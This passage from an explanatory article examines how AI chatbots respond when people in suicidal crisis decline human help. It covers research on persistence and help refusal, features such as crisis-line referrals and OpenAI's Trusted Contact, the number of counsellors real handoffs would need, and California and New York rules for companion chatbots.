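The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the conversations for NPR, said they called for "an exploration of why" the user didn't want to tell her therapist or anyone else. Whiteside and Reiley both saw deep shame in what the user had written. A phone number doesn't address shame, and she already had a professional to talk to. She might have needed help telling her therapist, such as two sentences to show at the next appointment.

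Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have confided more in the people around her and might still be alive. Nobody can know this from one case. People hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists long before chatbots existed. Reiley's daughter also used an older version of ChatGPT than the versions Nepal and colleagues tested.

### How long to keep trying

A person who refuses help has made a decision about her own life, and she may have good reasons. She may have found a helpline useless before, or fear losing her children. If the chatbot repeats its advice, she may conclude that it isn't listening and close the window, and then nobody is in touch with her. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 81.2% of participants had received generic or repetitive replies from an AI, and 64% of those who had thought it should not reply that way. People who received more such replies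 also reported worse outcomes, although this may be because people in greater distress receive more of them.

One reason to persist is that a first refusal is often not final. On Koko, 43.3% of those who said they were unlikely to use a crisis service later reported having tried one. Nepal and colleagues also point to "help negation", the tendency of people with more severe symptoms to be less willing to seek help. If suicidal thoughts make someone refuse, the refusal is weaker evidence of what she would want when she felt better. A chatbot that dropped the subject after one refusal would then be most likely to drop it with the people who most need help.

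Both arguments are sound, and they conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot can keep help available without pressing the person to accept it. Nepal and colleagues recommend borrowing from courses that teach ordinary people to respond to suicide risk. One of them, Question, Persuade, Refer, trains people to ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and connect her to it. Persuading her means finding out what keeps her from accepting help and trying to solve it.

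The right response then depends on why the person refuses. Someone who doesn't want police involved needs to know what a particular helpline does, and someone who just wants to chat might prefer a text line to a phone call. The survey participant who couldn't go into hospital had a husband with Alzheimer's disease whom they couldn't leave. Discussing who could sit with him for a night might help, but repeating a crisis number would not.

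How hard the chatbot presses should also depend on the danger. If the drinker wants to keep a drinks diary and declines to speak to a nurse, the chatbot can mention once that the offer stands and then drop the subject. If her hands shake when she goes without wine, it should explain why someone needs to examine her and ask why she is reluctant. If she worries about what the nurse will write down, it should not promise that her records can never reach a court. It could suggest that she ask a lawyer about the records, but not that she wait for an answer before seeing a doctor about the shaking.

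When someone with suicidal thoughts refuses to talk to a human, the chatbot might accept the refusal for the moment, ask what makes it hard to talk to anyone, keep checking whether she is safe, and bring up help again when something changes. If she is about to act, it should keep urging her to contact emergency services or get near another person, because annoying her would do much less harm than staying silent. These are judgements, since nobody has yet tested which kind of persistence leads people to get help. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, lists how to handle handoffs when users don't want them as one of the main unsolved problems in this field.

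A trial could compare three responses to a first refusal: dropping the subject, repeating the referral, and asking about barriers. Researchers would need to count actual contacts with a helpline, because the Dutch trial shows that people can become more willing to call without becoming more likely to click. They would also need to record how many people left the conversation, because a chatbot that drives away reluctant people could otherwise appear successful based on those who remain.

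### What companies offer in late 2026

The most common feature is still a message or banner with the number of a crisis line. Reuters (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine, a New Zealand company that directs users to crisis support. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, the partnership gives users local helplines that they can contact with one click. People in distress don't have to search for a number that works in their country, and they can reach a live counsellor. This is still a referral, because they have to contact the helpline themselves.

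In May 2026 OpenAI added an optional ChatGPT feature called Trusted Contact. A user names someone, who has to agree to the role. If ChatGPT later detects talk of suicide or self-harm, it tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained staff reviews the case. If they see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message includes nothing the user wrote.

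This is an alert rather than a referral or handoff as defined above, because it doesn't depend on the user making contact in the middle of a crisis and doesn't pass on the conversation. One advantage is that users give consent in advance, when they are calmer. But Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people can get round it by using another account, and that an invited contact who declines could add to the user's distress. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) adds that someone already in crisis may find it hard to set up. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers.

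Fear of burdening others may be the biggest limit on the feature's use. Naming a contact means asking somebody to be available in an emergency, and many people turn to an AI to avoid making that kind of request. People who have nobody they trust can't use the feature at all.

Wilcox would like companies to work with services such as 988 so that a trained person could join the conversation. With Trusted Contact, a human at OpenAI may already look at a user's case, but that person writes to the contact and not to the user. Staffing and training are therefore part of the obstacle to a real handoff.

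Roughly 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent to ChatGPT. If a counsellor spent 20 minutes with each of them, that would take 400,000 hours a week, or more than 13,000 counsellors each spending 30 hours a week in conversation. If only 21.8% accepted a handoff, the share of Koko's users who said they were very likely to use a crisis service, it would take about 2,900 counsellors. They would need to cover every time zone and dozens of languages, and crisis conversations often last longer than 20 minutes. OpenAI could afford a few thousand counsellors, but existing crisis lines would struggle to take that many callers without new funding.

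### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts. New York has had a similar requirement for AI companions since November 2025. Neither law requires a company to connect the user to a person, stay with them until someone answers, or find out whether anyone did.

Nearly all the chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' audit already met these laws' requirements in their first reply, although the audit tested general-purpose models and the laws cover companion chatbots. Nepal and colleagues note that current laws don't specify what a chatbot should do if the person refuses. A company could therefore comply by having its chatbot show the drinker a crisis number and then continue as her only confidant.

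A duty to hand conversations to a human would suit some services better than others. A clinic where patients reach a chatbot before a nurse has staff who can take over, so a regulator could reasonably require it to hand patients over during opening hours and publish how long they wait. A small company with a companion app has no such staff, and might respond to the same duty by blocking any conversation that mentions suicide. A more modest rule would require these companies to maintain a working connection to an existing crisis line, contribute to its costs, and record how many users who asked for a person reached one.
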